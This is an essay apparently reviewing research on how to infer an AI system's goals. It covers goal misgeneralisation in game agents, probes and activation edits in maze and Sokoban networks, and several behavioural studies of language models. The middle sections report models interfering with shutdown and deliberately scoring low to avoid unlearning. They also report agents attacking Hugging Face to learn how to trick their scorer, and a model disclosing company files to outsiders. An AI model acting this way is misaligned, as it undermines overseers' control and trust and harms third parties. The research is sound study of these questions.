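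This worry is greatest for animals, which usually need long training on the task, but it also applies to people. A second mental task normally disrupts the planner's pattern. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, which Akam and other colleagues published in 2021, cites evidence that it no longer does so after extensive training. People may therefore turn a plan into a routine that gives the same choices with less effort.

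The same paper redesigns the task to address this problem. The transition probabilities occasionally reverse, so that A now usually leads to the green screen. Someone who still follows the rule "green is being rewarded, so choose B" will then mostly reach the blue screen, while a planner who has noticed the reversal will choose A. An animal that went through enough reversals might learn a separate rule for each arrangement, so its behaviour just after each of the first few reversals is probably the most informative.

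Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), cited by Kuperwajs and colleagues, argue that apparent habits in the two-step task may come from planning with wrong assumptions about the task. For example, a person who thinks the transitions might change could see an unusual green screen and conclude that A now leads to green. If they win there, they have a good reason to choose A again, and that choice looks like habit. Clear instructions should make this less likely. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, a 2026 study with an 80 per cent chance of the usual transition, participants knew about both the transitions and the changing rewards.

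Both criticisms arise because the table of predictions assumes one particular habit learner and one particular planner, and other versions of each can behave differently. Reversals and instructions each rule out some of these versions, but no single change to the task rules out all of them.

### Estimating how far people look ahead

The two-step task has only two choices, so it can't show how deeply someone searches. Van Opheusden and colleagues studied search depth with a board game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing tokens on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. There are about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ positions in which play can continue, far too many to search completely.

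Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model of a player that scores a position by counting features, such as three tokens with room for a fourth, multiplying each count by a weight and adding up the results. The model then runs a best-first search, which keeps extending whichever line of play currently looks best for both sides, and prunes moves with low scores. To produce humanlike mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and leaves out a random selection of features on each turn, as if the player had failed to notice them.

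Suppose the model gives move A a score of 3 and move B a score of 2. It searches further into A and finds a reply that lowers A's score to $-1$. B now has the higher score, so the model searches B next, where the best reply lowers the score only to 1. Choosing A is consistent with a search that stops after the first step, and choosing B with a deeper search. A single choice is weak evidence of search depth, because a player who chose A may have searched deeper but overlooked a feature, and a player who chose B may have stopped after the first step but scored the positions differently. Many choices can distinguish these explanations, because the same feature weights must fit a player's moves in every position.

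There is no simple formula for the probability that such a model makes a given move. The researchers therefore run it repeatedly on the same position until it makes the move the person made. If this first happens on attempt $K$, their estimate of the logarithm of the probability is

$$-\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)$$

or 0 if the first attempt matches. A match on the fourth attempt gives about $-1.83$. They then search for the weights, pruning threshold and other settings that make a player's whole set of moves most probable.

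In the fitted models, stronger players search deeper and ignore fewer features, so part of their advantage comes from seeing the board more accurately. The estimated depth depends on the list of features. If experts recognise a pattern that is missing from the list, their better moves might inflate the estimate of how deeply they search.

Researchers can fit the model to some of a person's moves and predict the others to check whether it has merely fitted chance patterns in the data. They can also compare it with a version that has the same features but no search. Response times provide a more independent check, because the model is fitted only to moves. If people search as the model does, they should take longer in positions where its search takes longer to settle. Eye movements could show whether a player looks at the squares where the supposed line of play would continue.

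Another method is to train a neural network to predict people's moves and look for positions where it does much better than the search model. These positions show that people's moves follow a pattern the search model misses, though the network doesn't explain that pattern. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that this method led to several additions to the search model, including a bias in opening moves and changes to how it plays endgames.

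The board-game model also suggests that planning and habit can be combined. Like a chess engine, it looks ahead a few moves and then quickly scores the resulting position. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a more general version, called plan-until-habit, in which a person simulates some steps and uses stored values for the rest. This explains why people plan less deeply under time pressure.

Pruning seems to occur in simpler tasks too. The review describes an experiment in which people moved through a network of states, gaining or losing points at each step, and the best routes began with a large loss. People considered several routes but tended to abandon the unpromising ones early. For example, someone might reject a route that loses 70 points and then gains 140 because they never consider the second step. Or they might consider both steps but have a criterion that weighs large losses so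 heavily that they wouldn't accept one for a net gain of 70. Offering them the same loss and gain in a single step could help to distinguish these explanations.

Chess is harder to model, but there is far more data. One study cited in the review used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how much a deep search would improve on a shallow one in positions from more than 12 million online games. Players, especially stronger ones, thought for longer in positions where deeper search would help more, so they seem to have some sense of when planning is worth the time. It is less clear how they use that time. Some experiments found no difference between how experts and novices search, while others found that time pressure or counting backwards harmed experts' play more than novices', which would be expected if experts depend more on search. Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that no one has yet modelled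 the steps by which people plan in chess.

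## Behavioural tests that separate rival goals

The psychologists' experiments test how an agent selects its actions when its goal is fairly obvious, but a trained network's goal is usually in doubt. An observer can list the criteria that fit everything the network has done so far, then build a situation in which those criteria would lead to different actions.

For the maze mouse, the list of candidate criteria might contain reaching the cheese, reaching the square that was the top-right corner in training, and moving up and to the right wherever possible. Putting the cheese in the bottom-left corner separates the first criterion from the other two. The observer could separate the other two by adding rows and columns beyond the old corner. A mouse that wants to reach the old corner should stop there, while one that prefers to move up and to the right should keep going. These tests can only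 rule out candidates, because the true criterion may not be on the list.

The observer also has to allow for accidental successes. Suppose that in 30 of 100 test mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner. A mouse that seeks only the corner will still reach the cheese in all 30. If the mouse reaches the cheese in 35 mazes, only 5 successes come from the 70 mazes that separate the two goals, so its success rate in those mazes is about 7 per cent.

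### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of ability

A mouse that misses the cheese might want it but be unable to find the way. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) therefore count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation and its behaviour fits some other goal. Under their definition of capability, which they call provisional, a system is capable of a task if it can do the task well with a better prompt or with little extra training compared with learning from scratch. To test the mouse, one could briefly train a copy with the cheese in random places and see whether it learns to reach the cheese much faster than a new network does.

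The main example in "Goal Misgeneralization" (Shah et al., 2022) is an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner round every obstacle and kept doing so as it collected penalties, although it could observe its own reward. Throughout training, visiting the spheres in the right order and following the partner had required the same actions.

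Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices to test whether a system is competently pursuing some goal. In a small grid world, the comparison gave a probability of over 0.99 that a path leading reliably to the goal's old position came from an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a path that got stuck when the starting position changed. The comparison doesn't check whether the system could have achieved the intended goal.

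*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds two controls in a simplified version of the cheese maze. Changing the walls can cut the mouse off from the cheese, so the experimenters calculate the best possible score in each maze, which is the score of a mouse that takes a shortest path. They also score agents on the proxy goal of reaching the corner, because a mouse that misses the cheese but reaches the corner can still navigate.

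### How often the goals must come apart in training

Langosco and colleagues' other well-known experiment used CoinRun, a game from the same collection as the maze. The agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level.

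In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it partly wanted the coin, since the small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues then varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Random placement in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin, and higher percentages improved it further. The improvement at 2 per cent is surprising because an agent that ignores the coin would lose little reward. If it picks up about 55 per cent of randomly placed coins by accident, it loses only $0.02 \times 0.45$, or about 0.9 per cent, of the available reward.

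Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the maze's top-right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that going to the corner first adds few steps when the cheese is always nearby, so these mazes barely separate the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner, even though the cheese moves.

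In another version of the maze, both rival goals were visible objects. The mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, in training that favoured neither colour nor shape. It then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned to follow colour rather than shape.

An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only useful as a means to its reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by rewarding it for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it also tried to reach the on-screen icons of the keys it was already carrying.

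An agent's goal can fall between two rival candidates. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields gave protection but no reward. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training runs, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" led to similar behaviour. In 200-step test runs, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. It collected more shields than an agent trained on long runs, but fewer than one that always preferred shields would have. Training on 100-step runs, which included some time without monsters, removed the problem.

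The first test that rules out a goal may leave several others possible. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin could be heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested these two goals by making the wall passable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which ruled out the wall as its goal but was consistent with moving right.

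The test also revealed a mismatch between the two components used in training, an actor that chose the actions and a critic that estimated the value of each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. If the actor had followed those values, it would have stopped at the wall or come back. Anyone who inferred the goal from the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour, even though the actor had learned from the critic.

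Language models can show the same pattern without any further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. All ten examples fit both "ask for whatever you need" and "ask at least one question". Given $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering, which is consistent with only the second goal.

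### Models that interfere with a shutdown

The disputed goals are often more worrying in language models. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to later problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often did both.

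The warning separates obeying the shutdown from completing the task, but not completing the task from staying in operation. A model that wants to finish the problems and a model that wants to survive both have a reason to resist. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda set out to separate these in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They used a similar environment and changed the instructions step by step, with 1,000 runs of the model Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version:

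| Situation | If the model wants to finish its task | If the model wants to keep running | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown interrupts the task | Avoids or delays it | Avoids or delays it | 7% |
| The user has also asked the model to allow a shutdown | Depends on which instruction it puts first | Depends on how much it wants this | 84% |
| The user has also made clear that the shutdown takes precedence | Complies | Depends on how much it wants this | 100% |
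| The user adds that the model will be wiped and replaced | Complies | More likely to resist | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after the task, under the original instructions | Complies | Has a reason to resist | 100% |

The 7 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance. Most notably, the model tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the shutdown script. In the second version, some of the remaining 16 per cent involved interference, such as renaming the file. The model's written reasoning in these runs always mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing its progress.

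The last row is the most useful for separating the motives. Once the answers are in, a model that cares only about the task no longer has a reason to resist shutdown, but one that wants to keep running still does. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in this version (500 runs each) and under the clarified instructions. These results count against a strong drive to survive, but they don't exclude a weak one, since a model might slightly prefer to stay on and still do what it is told.

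"Ambiguity" does not fully describe the resistance that remains. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes a series of increasingly firm instructions to allow the shutdown, the last of which told models to put it above "literally any other instruction". This reduced resistance but did not end it. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they also worked less well than DeepMind's prompt. DeepMind's prompt also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because the model sometimes did nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. The successful wording therefore specified what to do as well as which instruction came first.

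Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It found that resistance varied greatly between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction less when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Like the other team, Palisade links the resistance to unfinished tasks, so the two teams disagree more about how worrying it is than about its cause.

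A commenter replied to Rajamanoharan and Nanda that the worry was always about how a system reasons, not about a basic love of survival. The commenter argued that a system that notices it can't finish its work if it is switched off is already reasoning in a way that could lead it to seek power for almost any goal. Clear instructions can block this in one case, the commenter said, but nobody can list every case beforehand. One of the two researchers answered that such reasoning about a particular task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment gives no additional evidence of that tendency. The commenter saw no sharp difference, since a system only has to notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

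They agree fairly well about what the models did, so repeating the same test would not settle much. It might help to train a goal into a model without mentioning it in the prompt, then tell the model to shut down. If the model resisted, the reason could not be a conflict between two written instructions.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that Palisade's results show that some models resist shutdown in some situations, which is a much weaker claim than that future systems will resist when the consequences would be catastrophic. It adds that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well be evidence against widespread resistance.

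### An agent with several motives

The shutdown experiments compared a few simple motives, but an agent may act from many at once. *Why did my model do that?* (Aditya and Gerson, 2026) describes a test in which the model Kimi K2.5 has to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files reveal that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, uses the company's product to watch ethnic minorities. The model told the investors about this, or otherwise raised the alarm, in 65 per cent of runs. It never did so when the files contained only routine business matters.

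Its reasoning mentioned human rights, the law, harm to investors and several other concerns. Aditya and Gerson removed these from the files one at a time. Without the ethical content, the rate fell to 35 per cent, while each of the other changes lowered it by about 10 percentage points or less. It fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several together. Removing one thing at a time may therefore miss some influences, because the others are enough to produce the same action.

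A further test changed who would receive the information. If the model's main goal was to stop the surveillance, it should have been most willing to tell people who could act on it. It disclosed the facts to the company's board in 88 per cent of runs, to a reporter in 29 per cent, to a regulator in 23 per cent and to a landlord in 11 per cent. Disclosure seemed to depend more on the recipient's financial stake than on their ability to do anything about the surveillance. Ethical concerns were still the largest single influence, so neither "it cares about ethics" nor "it protects investors" adequately describes the model by itself.

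### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) considers what the attacking agents hoped to gain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

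The agents may have wanted to steal solutions to their tasks, or they may have wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Either would help an agent get a passing score and could lead it to search the same private data, so the attack alone doesn't show which goal the agents had.

The circumstances suggest that the attack was aimed at the scorer. Many of the agents were already confident, correctly, that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a genuine solution. They had also worked out how to generate the expected answers, but didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. The agents had been trying to get round this supposed check for days, and the attack grew out of those attempts.

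This belief was false. OpenAI had not used such a check, and according to METR the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the answers they had. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to explain as an attempt to pass if we assume the agents understood the scoring, but given their false belief, it made sense for them to try to learn about the scorer.

METR also used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Since most agents showed both interests, these figures do little to separate the motives. When the classifiers had to choose a primary motive, they chose the scorer in about 60 per cent of cases and solutions or transcripts in about 30 per cent.

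The exact split is not very reliable. METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail, and it describes the two motives as often ambiguous. An agent might want to read another agent's transcript because it could reveal how the scorer works, so the 30 per cent may include agents that were not after solutions. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the classifier often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the classifier was misleading. What the agents already had and what they still lacked are stronger evidence that most of them wanted to learn about the scorer.

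Ambiguous instructions are a less plausible explanation here than in the shutdown experiments. The instructions limited agents to one specified weakness in their target. In the transcripts that METR checked for this, agents often acknowledged that their actions were outside the task, and METR found none that had concluded the attack was an intended part of it.

It is less clear that each agent was pursuing only its own score. Some ran experiments that helped the others but were likely to ruin their own chances. An agent that cared only about its own result should have refused unless it had almost no chance anyway, and many of the volunteers did think their chances were already close to zero. One agent with more to lose called off a risky experiment just before submitting. But agents often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and METR noticed no attempts to gain from the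 others' work without contributing. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to cooperate in certain cases, which may explain some of this, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

A controlled test could give stronger evidence of the agents' goals. Researchers could, for example, tell half of a new group of agents that the scorer looks only at the final answer. Agents that wanted to get round the supposed check would then have no reason to attack anyone, while those that wanted genuine solutions would still have a reason to do so. METR could not run this test on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

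### Unrealistic situations and suspicious models

The July incident had real consequences, but nobody had designed it so that different motives would lead to different actions. An experimenter can design a test this way, but the model may respond to the test's artificiality. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Gerson and Aditya, 2026) describes a number-guessing game whose code reveals where the answer is. Some models read the answer, but they may have treated the leak as part of the puzzle. A better test gives the model a task that could plausibly occur at work, such as editing an email with access to company files.

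A model may also suspect that it is being tested. In the first version of Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, 33 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's non-compliant runs raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The second version, which asked the model to allow a shutdown, produced far fewer non-compliant runs, but 89 per cent of them raised this possibility. Non-compliant runs without this suspicion therefore fell from about 620 to fewer than 20 out of 1,000. Most of the remaining non-compliance may have come from the model thinking it was solving a puzzle.

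One remedy is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically in both, which suggests that suspecting a test had little effect on its behaviour. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that finds its surroundings artificial from one that works out what the test measures, and only the second can aim for a particular result. But comparing runs in this way relies on what the model writes, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Making the situation more realistic helps with this problem too.

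### Results that depend on wording

In another of Gerson and Aditya's environments, the model read in a document that if it scored above 50 per cent in arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn some of its knowledge. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50 per cent in about 60 per cent of runs, although it could answer nearly everything correctly. In its reasoning, it often quoted a sentence about finding out whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted it to do badly. The low scores could be read as self-protection, but the model may have been trying to do what it thought the user wanted.

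Gerson and Aditya removed the sentence and rewrote the document so that the rule about scores no longer looked like an instruction to the model. In their most effective version, deliberate underperformance fell from 60.5 to 4.2 per cent in R1 and from 31.6 per cent to 0 in o3. They conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the underperformance. There is strong evidence that the original test did not show self-preservation, but the new version also moved the rule to a less prominent place. The drop might therefore partly reflect less attention to the threat, as well as a better understanding of the task.

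Experimenters can reduce this uncertainty by changing features one at a time and several together, rewording the request, and testing other models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had adjusted their instructions until Gemini complied, so they tried the same wording on o3 and o4-mini to check that it did not work only on Gemini. Even perfect compliance in a test does not rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted in 0.3 per cent of cases would still have a 5 per cent chance of showing none in 1,000 runs.

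A test can also suggest the behaviour it is meant to detect. Gerson and Aditya describe a test in which a note, apparently from an earlier copy of the model, advises the model to leave a file out of its report to avoid retraining. If the model leaves the file out, it may have the goal of avoiding retraining, or it may just be following the advice. The experimenter should therefore let the model discover the facts without also suggesting what to do and why.

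### Explanations chosen afterwards

Someone who reads a transcript can nearly always find a motive that fits. The model's own account is useful for suggesting motives but unreliable for choosing between them. Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once, and ethics was not the one it cited most often, even though removing the ethical content had the largest effect. Aditya and Gerson therefore recommend reading the reasoning first, testing the motives it suggests by changing the situation, and looking for agreement between methods that are unlikely to share errors.

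The experimenter should write down what each motive predicts before running the new test. Langosco and colleagues' passable wall is a good example, because "move right" and "go to the wall" predicted opposite behaviour in a situation the agent had never encountered. The evidence is much weaker if the experimenter chooses the explanation after trying many changes. If each of 20 irrelevant changes has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to matter, the chance that at least one will is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. Repeating the most striking change on a fresh set of runs would expose most of these false positives.

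## Finding the criterion inside game-playing networks

Behavioural tests can only compare goals that someone has thought of. Researchers can also examine a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Networks that play simple games are good subjects because a person who knows the game can recognise a plan in them.

Researchers looking inside a maze-solving network might find three things. Some activations may represent facts about the maze, such as where the cheese is, which are part of the world model. Others may represent the plan, which is the route the mouse is about to take. The network must also have a selection criterion, which makes it choose this route over the alternatives. The position of the cheese doesn't reveal the criterion, because a network that steers the mouse away from cheese must also represent its position. A single route doesn't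 reveal it either, because a mouse heading for the corner may pass the cheese on the way.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model that someone trains to read a particular fact from a network's activations. To find out whether a maze network represents the position of the cheese, one can run it on many mazes, train a probe to predict the position from the recorded activations, and test the probe on new mazes. If the fact has several possible values, a linear probe gives each value $k$ the score

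$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and picks the highest. Here $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ a list of learned weights. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one could work out the answer for itself.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the fact. For example, a network that always sends the mouse to the corner might still represent the cheese's position because its early layers detect every coloured object. To test whether the network uses the fact, experimenters change the activations while it runs and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. An activation intervention can set some activations to zero, replace them with activations from another maze, or add $w_k$ to them so that they represent the value $k$ more strongly. If changing the activations to represent cheese at the bottom left sends the mouse there, the network uses that information. Experimenters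 should also try random changes of the same size, since any large disturbance can alter a network's behaviour.

### Probing for cheese

Colognese and Jose (2023), in *High-level interpretability*, used probes to look for the objectives of maze-solving networks. They expect an objective to contain information about whatever in the current input relates to the target, and they expect the action-selection mechanism to use that information. They admit that these properties are weak, because facts in a world model can have both.

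Colognese and Jose compared three networks with the same architecture. Langosco and colleagues had trained two of them. One was trained with the cheese anywhere in a large 15-by-15-square region at the top right, and it reliably goes to the cheese. The other was the corner-seeking mouse. The third network had random weights and no training. Colognese and Jose typically used 1,500 images of mazes. They had no method for finding the action-selection mechanism, so they assumed it was in the middle and later layers, after the network had processed the image.

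As predicted, probes located the cheese more accurately from the middle and later layers of the cheese-seeking network than from those of the other two networks. Probes that used one small patch of the image at a time did better than chance even on the random network, because its layers pass on much of the original image. A moderately good score is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to track the cheese.

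Colognese and Jose then added a red gem to the mazes. Probes could read the positions of the cheese and the mouse from the later layers of the cheese-seeking network, but they could read the gem's position only about as well as from the random network. The gem's position was harder to read than the cheese's even from the original image, but the mouse's seemed harder still, and probes read it well from the later layers. Poor visibility therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

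The gem makes the experiment more informative about the criterion, because a complete map of the maze would include both objects. This network seems to have kept the one that matters to its choices. Colognese and Jose used this to build a simple detector, which predicts that the mouse is seeking the gem if the gem's position is easier to read from the network than the cheese's. The detector needs a list of possible targets, and it can't distinguish seeking a target from avoiding it.

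Probing also can't identify the corner-seeking network, because Colognese and Jose found the position of the top-right corner in all the networks. They are unsure how the corner-seeking network represents "top right", or whether it does. Its preference might consist only of fixed weights that favour steps up and to the right. Probes would have trouble finding such a preference, because they learn from differences between inputs and the weights are the same for every maze.

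Colognese and Jose originally described a probe's score as a stand-in for the mutual information between the activations and the fact that the probe reads. Nora Belrose pointed out in a comment that this can't be right, and they added the correction to the essay. A network computes its activations from its input, so for any fact $X$,

$$I(X;\,\text{activations}) \le I(X;\,\text{input})$$

Probes measure usable information, meaning information in a form that the probe can use. A layer can therefore score higher than the image itself, which would be impossible if probes measured mutual information. Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1 at random, and the cheese is on the left exactly when they are equal. The inputs fully determine where the cheese is, but a linear probe on them can be right about at most three of the four combinations. If the next layer computes whether the inputs are equal, a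 linear probe on that layer is always right, even though that layer adds no information. The low score for the gem may therefore mean that the network discarded the gem's position or that it kept the position in a form the probe couldn't use.

### Subtracting a goal

Jose had earlier tried to isolate an objective in a network's weights, as he describes in *Trying to isolate objectives*. He trained a network on one reward for a long time, so that it would know its environment well, then trained it on a different reward. He hoped that the second round would mainly change the objective. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights after the two rounds, the change is $\theta_B - \theta_A$. Subtracting this change from the first network gives the weights

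$$\theta_A - (\theta_B - \theta_A) = 2\theta_A - \theta_B$$

If the change represented a new goal, the resulting network might try to minimise the second reward. It would probably also have lost some of its skill, so Jose briefly retrained it on the first reward. The retrained network showed no visible tendency to minimise the second reward.

Jose concluded that the method had relied on two bad assumptions. The first was that the network works out its actions from separate stores of knowledge and goals, so that new training could change the goal without affecting the rest. The second was that reversing a weight change reverses its effect on the goal. Suppose a mouse's attraction to a gem is $\max(0, w)$, and training raises the weight $w$ from 0 to 2. Reversing the change gives $w = -2$, but the attraction is then 0, so the mouse ignores the gem instead of avoiding it.

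He suggested training copies of the network on many unrelated rewards and averaging the changes, so that those unrelated to the objective might cancel out. A commenter doubted that finding such a representation would be enough to control a goal. Someone who could read a person's brain might learn from certain neurons that the person was planning to get a banana. But if the banana served some larger purpose, the brain might compensate for any change to those neurons.

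### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, had more success by changing activations. They mainly studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse it controls sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

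In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated at a fork, always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and path distances from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for path length, so the mouse seems more attracted to cheese that is close in a straight line, even if the path to it is long. This resembles the context-dependent criterion "cheese if near, otherwise corner".

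A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but that other information in them also has an effect.

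Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by editing the layer's activations. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps that lead directly to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. The difference compounds over a path. If every step had the average probability, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3 per cent of the time with one channel edited and 2.6 per cent with all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

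In another experiment, they recorded the activations for a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. Jose's second assumption therefore fails for activations too.

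Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but they can also be seen as part of the world model. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests it changed the mouse's perception rather than its preferences. The mouse also sometimes ignored false cheese, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Whatever weighs the cheese against the corner is a large part of this mouse's criterion, and editing the channels did not locate it.

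In this network, there may be no difference between representing where the cheese is and representing where to go. If the mouse uses the cheese's position only to go there, the same activation could do both. One could separate the two by training a mouse to approach cheese under a green light and avoid it under a red one. If editing the channels to create false cheese then attracted the mouse under green and repelled it under red, the channels would represent a position, and the preference would have to be somewhere else.

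### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban requires more thinking ahead than a maze, where a player only has to find a route. The player must push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a type of network from 2019, called a DRC, that plays the game. It has three layers that run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels laid out like the board, and their activations carry over from one move to the next. The network has no built-in world model or search procedure, but it solves more puzzles if it has extra time before its first move.

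Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out to show that such a network plans. They count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction is one of four directions or "never". The simplest probes use only a square's 32 activations in one layer.

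These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so most of the computation needed to predict the network's moves happened in the network rather than in the probes. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also improved when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving. Since the probes predict what the network will do, this suggests that it was still refining its plan. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from such waiting only once the probes could decode its plans well.

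To test whether the plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route to a target. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction to the square where the long route began. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route:

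| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success varied widely from one set to another, but some of them worked quite often, which shows why the comparison is necessary. The trained probes still did much better in every case. The network therefore uses these activations to decide where to go.

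The interventions changed the plan but probably not the criterion. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, which might be necessary if the network still favored the short route and would otherwise plan it again. Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans is also less direct. It consists of examples in which the network first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one, or changed which box would go to which target.

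### How the network extends and drops a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain much of how this happens. They studied another DRC and could read its plan without probes, because some channels stand for a direction. If the "box right" channel is highly active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which represent the future moves of the boxes or the player.

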